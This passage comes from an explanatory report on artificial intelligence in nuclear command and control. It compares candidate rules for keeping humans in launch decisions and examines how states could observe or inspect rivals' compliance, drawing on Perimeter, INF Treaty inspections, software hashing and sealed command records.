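or 9 per cent. If a second system with the same error rates and no shared faults also reports an attack, the probability rises to about 99 per cent. If the second display draws on the same AI as the first, it will always agree, and the probability stays at 9 per cent even though the leader now sees two confirmations. Partial overlap does a lot of damage too. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that fools both systems, two alarms together mean only about a 49 per cent chance of a real attack.

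In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer, which then displayed a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have identified the attack as real, since a realistic training tape contains everything a real attack would produce. Officers found the mistake by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations, whose readings hadn't passed through the computer that held the tape.

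### First candidate: no machine may issue a launch order

The simplest rule would forbid a state from building any route by which a valid launch order could reach its forces without a person deciding to send it. Aleteia's *Nobel Laureates Call for End of AI Assisted Nuclear Arms Race* (2026) quotes a similar principle from the Rome meeting, that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch.

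The definition needs care because a leader could decide in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. Once someone had switched it on, Perimeter would pass the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. Without the crew, it would have broken this rule even though it used no machine learning. A treaty should therefore ban launch orders by any machine, however it is programmed.

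Evidence of a breach would come from wiring plans, tests and the handling of codes. If a valid message needs a code that people keep in a safe, a computer without that code can't compose the message. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, also proposes a physical barrier, with no physical connection between launch authority and the algorithms that help with early warning. Inspectors could confirm that there is no cable more easily than they could check what a program does.

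This rule would forbid almost no useful AI. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and Shanahan says automated launch authority is relatively easy to ban. But the rule also wouldn't prevent much that states are likely to do. Lin's automated chain complies with it, with or without Kimball's gap. Even with the gap, a leader can read a bad recommendation on one side and give the order on the other.

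### Second candidate: no machine learning in attack warning

This rule would outlaw Lin's chain. It would ban any machine-learning program between the sensors and the officers who report an attack. Inspectors would look for fitted-parameter files, training data and software contracts. They wouldn't have to judge how much the officers relied on a program, because its presence alone would break the rule.

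It is hard to define what counts as machine learning. Lin describes it as statistics and as just another way of programming a computer. Engineers can set the alarm threshold in ordinary radar software by fitting it to past recordings, and a treaty would have to say at what point this becomes machine learning. A state could also use a learned model to find good thresholds and then write them into conventional code by hand. "Attack warning" is just as hard to define. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence work and conventional sensors will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, perhaps without the decision-makers knowing. For example, an officer who has just read an AI-written summary of enemy movements may take an ambiguous radar signal more seriously.

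The rule would also ban the software most likely to prevent false alarms, including Northrop's filter and programs that detect a failing sensor. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened without modern machine learning. The ban still has some merit, because engineers can in principle trace how conventional code reached its answer, whereas nobody can read an advanced model's reasoning from its parameters. But it would exclude a lot of useful AI, and a determined state could blur the boundary it sets.

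### Third candidate: named human acts and an independent warning

The third rule would require specific people to take specific steps before any launch, and at least one source of warning would have to reach them without passing through AI. For example, a warning officer might have to examine the readings from one radar directly and state how confident she is. The leader would have to hear this from her, not from a screen, before giving an order, and two officers would have to authenticate that order. The US Congress's phrase "positive human actions" is close to this rule, but it applies only to carrying out the president's decision.

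A state would break the rule by skipping or automating one of these acts, or by running both sources of warning through the same model. The evidence would include written procedures, staff rosters, data connections and exercise records. An auditor could also feed data showing a fake attack into the AI system during an exercise and see whether the officers stop the false alarm. This test matters because automation bias can lead officers to perform a required act as a formality, and a roster shows only that someone was on duty.

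The list of acts can draw some material from years of UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons. According to Su and colleagues, states in those talks thought operators need enough information about the system and its surroundings, the ability to exercise judgment, and the power to limit the system's tasks, change its objectives or switch it off. It would be hard to get states to agree to apply such a list to nuclear forces, because Russia objects to writing such concepts into international agreements. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

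The third rule permits most useful AI. States could use AI to filter sensor data, fuse it and plan with it, as long as they kept a separate channel. They couldn't replace the older channels with a single fused display, so they would have to keep paying for radar crews who might seem redundant.

It would also take time, which some states don't have. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. People couldn't complete a useful series of acts in that time. The rule would in effect forbid Pakistan to launch in response to such a warning, and it would make it harder for the United States and Russia to launch before enemy warheads land. These restraints may be the rule's greatest benefit. Lin argues that nobody can assess AI in nuclear command without considering a country's forces and doctrine,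 since a country without vulnerable missile silos has no need to launch on warning. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning. Governments that value the option to launch on warning will object to the third rule because it would restrict that option.

A workable agreement would probably combine the first rule with a modest version of the third, such as requiring one warning channel without AI and one officer who must report what it shows.

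### Where the proposals of 2025 and 2026 disagree

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, preferably in a binding agreement, and to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. These are automatic barriers that block any step towards nuclear use that a human has not approved. He would also ban AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or new targets during a war. States would regularly report their use of AI in nuclear command to a standing group of experts. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also calls for independent audits.

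Su and colleagues suggest a slower approach, in which nuclear-armed states first discuss which features of AI they find destabilising, function by function, and keep these talks separate from those on conventional autonomous weapons. National regulators would then set safety standards that are stricter for riskier uses, as in the European Union's AI Act, and might also require a shutdown mechanism. Su and colleagues expect much of this to happen inside each state because the systems are so sensitive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also relies on states examining themselves, urging every nuclear-armed country to hold a fail-safe review that takes account of AI.

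Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", often through systems outside nuclear command. His 2025 article called for disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options, and for studies that trace AI's influence across conventional and nuclear systems. It also found no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission because they help it analyse and interpret large amounts of data. This supports Shanahan's concern about indirect influence, though it doesn't show that AI has entered the warning or launch systems.

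His disclosure rule would address more of the danger than Kimball's firebreaks, but it would be much harder to check, because a firebreak is at a known point in a command system, while generative AI could enter an assessment through any analyst's computer.

Kimball and Lin disagree about war planning. Lin considers choosing targets in advance a relatively safe use of AI because people have time to review the results. Time for review is one of six conditions that Lin thinks lower the risk. The others are low stakes, similar commercial uses, a clear way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the ability to carry on if the AI fails, and a way to limit the damage. Routine maintenance forecasts meet most of these conditions, and attack assessment meets hardly any. War planning meets some and fails others. Planners can check a flight path against fuel and terrain, but they can't test whether striking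 a list of targets would end a war or widen it, and the stakes are extremely high. Kimball's ban therefore makes more sense for choosing targets than for plotting routes to them.

They also disagree about whether to seek agreements at all. Lin expects any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command to be "fundamentally unverifiable", because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a state could disguise the code's purpose. He therefore recommends that each state restrain itself. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests instead that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for cooperation than other AI or nuclear issues. Lin's objection is very strong against a ban on machine learning, where the breach is a piece of code, but weaker against a rule about human acts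 and separate warning channels, where part of the evidence would lie in people, procedures and cables.

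## What other states can observe from outside

A state that has no right to inspect a rival must rely on observables to judge whether the rival has delegated nuclear functions to a machine. An observable is a sign that another party can detect and that is more likely to appear if a state breaks a rule than if it keeps it. Fresh earth and concrete trucks are good observables for a banned missile silo, but it is harder to identify observables for banned software.

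### Lin's case against verification

The ease of disguising code is only one reason for Lin's verdict of "fundamentally unverifiable." *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also argues that limits on AI would have no precedent in nuclear arms control. Past treaties mostly covered activities a rival could see by satellite, such as building submarines and silos or testing missiles. Work on AI happens indoors, and civilian interests drive most of it. Each party would also give up potentially useful software in exchange for a promise it couldn't check.

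Lin mainly worries about AI that could help one country destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike, for example by finding its submarines. He extends his conclusion to any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command. His standard, "high-confidence verification", is demanding. A treaty that fell short of it might still be worth having if outsiders could notice enough to make cheating risky, so it matters how much the available signs would change a reasonable observer's view of whether a state is complying.

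### What it means to see nothing

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has built a banned silo. Its satellites search and find nothing. If the rival is complying, the chance of this result is 0.95, with the remainder being false alarms. If the rival is cheating, the chance is only 0.05, because a silo is hard to hide. The probability that the rival is cheating is now

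(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. For banned software, suppose the chance of seeing nothing is still 0.95 if the rival complies, but 0.90 if it cheats. Then the result is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. The government has searched and is almost exactly as suspicious as before.

Detecting an apparent violation wouldn't prove cheating either. An apparent silo would raise the government's estimate of the probability of cheating from 10 to 68 per cent, but an apparent sign of banned software would raise it only to 18 per cent, because such a sign would appear just twice as often when a state is cheating as when it is honest.

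These numbers are invented, and the 0.90 matters most. If outsiders could notice half of all software breaches, noticing nothing would lower the probability of a breach to 5.5 per cent, which is some reassurance. Whether they could notice that many depends on the signs around the software. The table gives one possible sign for each of eight channels, with an innocent explanation for each sign.

| Channel | Possible sign of delegation | Innocent explanation |
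|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New power lines and cooling units at a warning centre | Ordinary office computing |
| Intercepted communications | Launch orders follow warnings within seconds | A scripted drill |
| Exercises and missile tests | Missiles launch with no sign of activity by their crews | A test of a backup radio link |
| Alert posture | Forces react faster than leaders could confer | Commanders already hold authority to launch |
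| Procurement and budgets | A tender for software that assesses attacks | A trial that leads nowhere |
| Doctrine and official writing | A manual drops a step in which an officer confirms a warning | Another officer now does it |
| Staffing | Smaller watch crews, more machine-learning engineers | Budget cuts and routine modernisation |
| Human sources | An engineer describes the system | The engineer is mistaken or lying |

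### Satellites and intercepted signals

Satellite images show most about silos, radars and bases, and analysts use them to infer how a country plans to fight. Su and colleagues report that the United States has cited China's new silos as evidence that China may be moving to launch on warning. Some analysts suspect India of making the same move, partly because it stores its Agni missiles in sealed canisters that let crews keep the warheads attached. A country that plans to launch within minutes of a warning has more reason to automate its warning system. But that is only a motive, and Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts.

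Images can also contradict an official claim. In December 2019 the Russian defence ministry announced that its first regiment of Yars mobile missiles in the Altai region had taken up combat duty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces* (2020) described the announcement as premature because equipment had reached only one regiment's garrison by that month. Images may not reveal new software, which needs no such delivery of equipment and may be installed over existing cables.

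Outside observers can find a building more easily than they can work out what it is for. The Soviet Union began digging a heavily protected command centre into Yamantau Mountain, in the Urals. Outsiders knew about the site, but *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by the Russian analyst Pavel Podvig, says only that it was "quite possible" that its staff were meant to order retaliation if the leadership died. A new computer hall would pose the same problem. Satellites might pick up its cooling units, but they couldn't show whether the computers inside were processing payroll or classifying missile tracks. There may not even be a new building to see, because running a finished AI model takes much less hardware than training a large one, and an existing room may be enough.

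Intercepted signals were central to monitoring missiles during the Cold War. Soviet test missiles radioed measurements to the ground during flight, and American stations picked up the signals. The SALT II treaty of 1979 barred both sides from encrypting these signals when doing so would impede verification. Software developers have no similar need to broadcast, because they can test a program on a closed network.

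An eavesdropper who can't read encrypted messages may still be able to see when a state sends them, and the timing might reveal something about how it makes launch decisions. If launch orders in realistic drills regularly followed warnings within five seconds, no officer could have weighed the evidence in between. But a state could hide such a short gap by using buried cables or adding a delay.

### Perimeter

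The best-documented case of near-delegation shows how little other states can learn by watching a missile test. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. Nine years later Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, revealed in the New York Times that the first missile had transmitted the launch command to the second.

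The exercise tested Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles, which let the station act by itself. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in its silo, which launched towards Kamchatka.

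In a war, the Soviet Perimeter system would have run checks before giving the bunker crew the power to launch. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes these checks, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build the system. Perimeter used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions. If it detected one but its links to the General Staff still worked, and there were no further signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it was designed to shut down on the assumption that someone in authority was alive.

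If the crew decided to launch, command rockets would take off and broadcast the launch order over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Missiles in silos could then launch without action by their own crews.

Outsiders learned all this from people who knew about the system. Yarynich cautiously gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), and Blair also interviewed others who had designed and operated the system. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it. The Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator at the time hadn't either. Some US officials did know something about it by 1993, since Blair says they confirmed key details.

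Experts still disagree about how much the people in the bunker had to do. In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team needed to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. Yarynich stressed that the team "can" launch, meaning that it could also refuse, and said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that involved no humans. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan was for the command rockets to launch automatically unless someone stopped the countdown, but the Soviet leadership worried that nobody would be able to stop it and, "by all indications", never deployed the system in that form.

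A rule against delegation would depend on this disputed point. Outside observers couldn't have settled it by watching the 1984 test, because the two missiles would have followed the same paths whether an officer or a circuit had released the first one.

Much about Perimeter's hardware is now public. *No plans to reduce the number of missile divisions* (2016), a post on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, places Perimeter's command missiles with a division at Yur'ya. So analysts know which base to watch, but not what its crews must do before a launch.

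Yarynich thought it was foolish to keep Perimeter secret, since automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. According to Thompson, the Soviet military kept quiet because it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and because it had built Perimeter partly to calm its own leaders, who could wait out a doubtful alarm if they knew that retaliation was certain. A state that automates the assessment of warnings doesn't even have Yarynich's reason to announce it. By doing so, it would admit that a machine's mistake could start a war and show an attacker what to corrupt.

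### Other tests, and forces on alert

Even repeated tests may leave a weapon's purpose unclear. The Russian missile 14A042, part of the Nudol system, has flown at least ten times since 2014, according to American intelligence data reported in Hendrickx's *Aerostat*. Analysts still disagree about whether it is mainly for shooting down missiles or satellites. A test of software would be harder to interpret, because observers could see the same launch whether a human or the software made the decision.

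Outsiders also try to estimate how many missiles a country keeps ready and how fast it could fire them. RECNA (2021), a research centre at Nagasaki University, estimated that about 160 Russian ballistic missiles were on high alert, able to launch within 15 minutes. It also cited an estimate of 96 per cent for Russia's deployed land-based missiles. TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces* gives a similar official figure of at least 95 per cent. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because 96 per cent of Russia's roughly 300 land-based missiles would be nearly twice 160. If estimates of something as physical as missile readiness can differ this much, estimates of how much thinking a computer does will be even less reliable.

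Reaction times look more promising. Su and colleagues report that Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could respond "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. That leaves time for a hurried human decision, but a response within a few seconds would not, unless someone had made the decision beforehand.

Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Similar conditions activated the Soviet Perimeter system. A rival would have had trouble telling from the timing of a response whether it came from a human commander or a machine.

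### Reading military shopping lists

A military that buys software from companies has to tell them what it wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published between January 2023 and December 2024. The PLA made the requests public to attract bids, especially from companies that had never worked with it.

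The researchers used keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out the AI-related requests from a larger collection. The model also translated them into English and extracted the main details of each project. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. Language models thus already sort and translate this kind of evidence, though people still interpret it. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4.1-mini and could presumably take on more of the interpretation.

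The PLA requested AI for a wide range of tasks. Some requests were for software to merge data from satellites, drones and other sensors, or to help commanders choose targets. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for programs to predict political unrest and international crises from news and social media. Many were for ways to find objects under water, including submarines. This is close to Lin's main worry, because submarines carry the missiles most likely to survive a first strike.

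Most requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, and none of their main findings concerns nuclear warning or launch. This absence is very weak evidence of restraint, because a military that was automating its launch system would be unlikely to advertise for bids. The crisis-prediction programs may matter more, because they could influence nuclear decisions indirectly, as Shanahan fears, even if the warning system itself uses no AI.

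The requests also don't show what the PLA ended up using. Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, though a company can win a contract and deliver something that nobody uses. CSET's earlier study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covered 2,857 award notices from the same two years and identified 1,560 winning organisations, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*.

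Later records sometimes name the AI model. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for translation, flight path analysis and other tasks. Another request was for DeepSeek-based software to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. Reuters (2025) found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders that year. Knowing the model's name is useful because anyone can download many of DeepSeek's models. A rival could run the same model and look for typical mistakes, although the PLA may have modified its copy.

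These studies weaken one part of Lin's argument. He treats AI's civilian character as a reason outsiders can't see it, but the Chinese military's need for civilian suppliers led it to disclose thousands of its plans in public requests. This source of information may not last, since the requests were no longer online by the time Probasco and colleagues published their study.

Budgets show less detail. A budget line for modernising a warning centre could pay for new radios or for software that determines what counts as an attack.

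### What officials and officers write

Chinese military journals discuss AI at length. *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (Yuan, 2026) draws on articles including one from 2024 about AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence and one from 2026 about generative AI in future wars. Such writing can reduce suspicion as well as raise it. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who warns that opaque AI in nuclear control systems and similar facilities would complicate decisions in an emergency. If many Chinese specialists share this worry, their government may be less eager to delegate such decisions to AI.

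Scholars don't usually get to see launch procedures. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country's military integrates AI is "obviously a well-kept secret".

Official announcements can be vague about software even when a government wants to show it off. The third generation of the Russian missile forces' command system reportedly appeared in 2008. In December 2011 the forces announced that the fourth would arrive in 2012, and in 2013 they said they were installing a "fifth-generation" system that allowed flexible targeting. These announcements gave outsiders little idea what had changed, though Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2013) concluded that each generation was probably a moderate upgrade.

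Analysts may learn more about motive from written sources. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control specialist, argues in the same ChinaTalk interview that Russia automated part of its command system because it doesn't trust its people to carry out a launch order. Probasco and colleagues find a related concern in China, where the PLA hopes decision-support software will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers. An analyst might therefore start with more than 10 per cent suspicion. But leaders who distrust their officers may also distrust machines, and according to Yarynich, the Soviet high command rejected every fully automatic system its designers offered.

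### Crews, defectors and archives

Outsiders can follow the people in nuclear forces surprisingly well. The blog Russian Defense Policy traced one general's career from a missile regiment to a division in Irkutsk, then to one of Russia's three missile armies and its military academy. TASS says that about 6,000 people are on duty in the missile forces each day. A sharp fall in that number might suggest that machines had taken over some of the work, but the most worrying kind of delegation need not reduce it, because a full crew can approve whatever the computer recommends.

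Someone who has worked inside the system can explain what the crew does, but much of this knowledge comes out late. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* introduces a two-volume study from 1995, for which a Pentagon contractor interviewed former senior Soviet defence officials. The officials described leaders who recognised that nuclear war would be a catastrophe even while they prepared to fight one. The interviews showed that American intelligence, despite its satellites, had misjudged Soviet intentions for decades.

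Spies can be quicker. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence ran a project called RYAN to detect preparations for a surprise Western nuclear attack, which included a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for Britain, told his handlers about it while it was still running. Outsiders got a fuller picture much later from East German secret police files, which German archivists put online in 2013. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* presents them in translation. RYAN is encouraging because a rival did learn about a secret warning programme in time to react, but Britain needed an agent inside the KGB to do so, and a treaty can't depend on having one.

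### Combining weak signs

Each channel reveals little about software, but a government would use them all. Suppose it checks all eight, and each has the same probability as before of showing nothing: 0.95 if the rival complies and 0.90 if it cheats. If the channels are independent and all eight show nothing, the estimated probability that the rival is cheating falls from 10 per cent to 6.7 per cent. That is still more than ten times the figure after a single search for a silo that finds nothing. Real channels would probably lower the estimate less, because a state that hides one sign will try to hide the others.

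A good human source can change the level of suspicion more. If a credible insider has a 30 per cent chance of reporting a rival that is cheating, and the chance of a false report about an honest state is 1 per cent, a report would raise suspicion from 10 to 77 per cent. The absence of a report would lower it only to 7.3 per cent. Outside observation of software can therefore sometimes expose a cheat, but it can do very little to clear an honest state. Lin is right that it can't provide high confidence in compliance, but his word "fundamentally" is too strong if it means that a cheat would run no risk of exposure.

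That fear has some deterrent value. In the earlier illustration of inspections, deterring a cheat took a 40 per cent chance of detection. If outsiders had a 30 per cent chance of learning about a breach, inspectors would need only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting it themselves to bring the total to 40 per cent. This assumes that the victim learns of the breach in time to respond. Outsiders learned of Perimeter nine years after the test, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

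## Inspecting military software and computing hardware

Outside observation can do little to show that a state is complying with limits on military AI, so a state that wants to convince its rivals would have to let them inspect its systems. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes verification as challenging for any software-based military capability, but achievable by several possible methods. How much an inspection could prove would depend on what the host state allowed inspectors to examine.

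### A software inspection, step by step

Suppose two states have agreed to keep machine learning out of attack warning, and one of them opens its main warning centre to inspectors. The host first declares the computers, the programs on each one and the sources of their data. Inspectors then examine the code in a room that the host controls. If they find nothing banned, they record a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and seal the computer cabinets. On the next visit, they check the seals, hash the files again and compare the results.

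*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a CSET report, illustrates hashing with the Book of Genesis. A standard hash function turns the book's 39,808 words into a string of 64 characters. A small change to the text would produce a completely different string, and recovering the text from the string is impractical. Inspectors can therefore leave with a hash of the software without taking a copy of the software itself.

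A hash can still reveal which software a warning centre uses. If the program is commercial, a rival could hash every version on sale, find the match and look up its known security flaws. The host can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

A bigger problem is that inspectors can read a conventional program, given enough time, but not a trained model. They can confirm that the model's file exists and test how it responds to examples, but they can't tell from those tests how it would respond to an attack unlike any of the examples. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that research into the inner workings of neural networks is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept. This limitation matters little for a ban on all models, since finding one proves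 a violation, but it matters a lot for a rule that permits only models that behave in a certain way.

The host can also change the software after the inspectors leave. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that a state could pass an inspection and soon afterward upload software that lets a weapon attack by itself. Comparing hashes later would catch the switch only if the banned version was still installed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors on short-notice visits reached the site within nine hours. That is too little time to hide much at a missile base, but a technician could reinstall the approved software in minutes.

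Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the system with a device that periodically hashes the system's code and broadcasts the result to the other side. This would help the other side detect changes between visits, provided the device hashed the software in use and not a clean copy stored to pass the check. But few governments would want a nuclear warning centre to contain a transmitter that a rival had helped design.

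Legitimate updates also make inspection harder. If each of the US Air Force's 100 or more NC3 systems received one security patch a month, inspectors would see at least 1,200 changes a year, each producing a hash that didn't match the previous version's. They would have to examine each new version, trust the host's account of what changed, or ask the host to leave known flaws unfixed.

Finally, inspectors see only what the host declares. The IAEA had this problem, especially before the 1990s, when it designed its safeguards around declared nuclear sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the agency repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, though all the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. An undeclared copy of a warning program would be harder to find than an undeclared enrichment plant, because it needs only a server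 in another room rather than a large building and a lot of equipment.

Ruling all this out would require states to expose most of their nuclear command systems, which they are likely to refuse to do. The more promising proposals would therefore let inspectors check one property while the rest of the system stays hidden.

### Opening one part of the system

Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors don't need to see all of a system's software. Many experts assume they do, because any part they haven't seen might contain an AI that controls the rest. But a military drone, for example, has many subsystems, and only some of them are involved in firing its weapons. He proposes opening those subsystems to inspectors as "verification zones" and leaving the others closed. Inspectors would assume that the closed parts contain AI, and would trace where the weapon's instructions come from. If no instruction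 to fire can come from a closed part, they don't need to know what that part contains.

A small program called a checkpoint would screen instructions sent to the weapon and accept them only from approved sources. It could let a navigation AI send coordinates but not commands to fire. Inspectors could focus on this program, which might be short and simple enough for them to understand fully.

In nuclear command, the open zone could be the equipment that composes and sends launch messages, while warning software, war plans and intelligence stay closed. This arrangement would suit a rule that no machine may issue a launch order, because inspectors would only need to confirm that the warning software has no route to the transmitter. Neither the rule nor the inspections would stop a leader from acting on an AI's mistaken assessment.

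Existing systems are not built for this. Mittelsteadt concedes that their parts are often too interconnected to separate neatly, that a checkpoint could slow them down, and that opening any part creates a security risk. He expects states to adopt such designs gradually as they build new systems.

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips, which would reveal less than reading code. If the weapon-release subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. He recommended this only as a first check, since ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly. The check has become less reliable since 2021. Small models run well on ordinary processors, so inspectors could miss a banned program on an old chip. Many ordinary processors also now include circuits designed for AI, which could cause false alarms.

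Another of his ideas uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they work. A sensor would learn the patterns that the approved software produces and report any unfamiliar one, without reading the code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a very similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar can change the patterns. The sensor would also need an extremely low false-alarm rate. If it checked once a minute and wrongly flagged one check in 1,000, it would raise more than 500 false alarms a year. Armed forces also shield their most sensitive computers, because a spy could use escaping radiation to work out what the computers are processing. The host would therefore have to let the sensor inside the shield.

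### Keys and sealed records

A simpler way to require human action is to run the circuit that carries a launch command through a switch that closes only when someone turns a key, so no program can complete the circuit alone. Inspectors could trace the wires, watch an officer operate the switch, and seal the cabinet, all without learning the launch codes. Rewiring the cabinet would take longer than replacing a software file and would probably leave more evidence.

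Such an interlock is evidence only about the circuit it is in. Inspectors could have checked every key switch in the control centres of Soviet missile crews, and they would have found them all in order but missed Perimeter, which could bypass those crews. Inspectors also can't learn from an interlock whether the officer thought about the decision or just turned the key when a light came on.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes sealed records for remotely operated weapons, such as armed drones, as a way to check afterwards that a person ordered each attack. Gubrud and Altmann wanted such a check because they considered it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option.

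In their scheme, the control console records what the operator saw, the commands they gave, and a video that includes their hands on the controls. It also records identity codes for the operator and the commander, which might be stored in physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and receives a copy of the console's hash. If the weapon fired before the command, or never received the hash, that console didn't control the attack.

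Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the fighting. Months later they can ask for the full record of a particular attack and check that it produces the same hash. In his update, Altmann suggests choosing some attacks at random and others because something looked wrong, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could have controlled. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. The scheme still needs development, testing and a systematic search for ways to cheat.

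It would need changes for nuclear command, because an audit a few months after an attack would be of little use. States would have to record exercises and real warnings instead. Warning centres regularly assess missile tests and space launches, and each assessment could produce a sealed record showing when the AI gave its answer, when an officer looked at the independent radar, and what she reported. These records would suit a rule that requires particular human acts.

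Suppose a centre seals 200 such records a year and inspectors open 20 at random. If officers had skipped the radar check in 20 of the 200 cases, the inspectors would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. If officers had skipped it only twice, the chance would be 19 per cent. So inspectors could learn fairly well from the records what a centre normally does, but not what it would do in a crisis, when officers might have much less time.

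A hash also proves only that nobody changed the record after the box sealed it. A state could feed the console a staged or computer-generated video of an officer at work, and the box would seal it just as reliably. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

### Checking a missile without opening it

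Nuclear inspectors have more experience of checking one property while the rest stay hidden. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Fujimoto and Benz describe the two missiles as externally identical, but the American concern was specifically about the sealed canister that carried the SS-25 on its launcher. The United States feared that such a canister might hide an SS-20, according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of an official history of the inspections.

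Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, which pass through the canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Those readings became the benchmark for later inspections. At a converted base, inspectors could take readings outside each canister. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark; otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever its reading.

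With a tolerance of 50 per cent, inspectors could tell one warhead from three, but the measurement would be useless for studying a warhead's design. The provision for this measurement was the only one in the treaty that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons, according to the Sandia National Laboratories paper *Radiation detection in treaty verification*.

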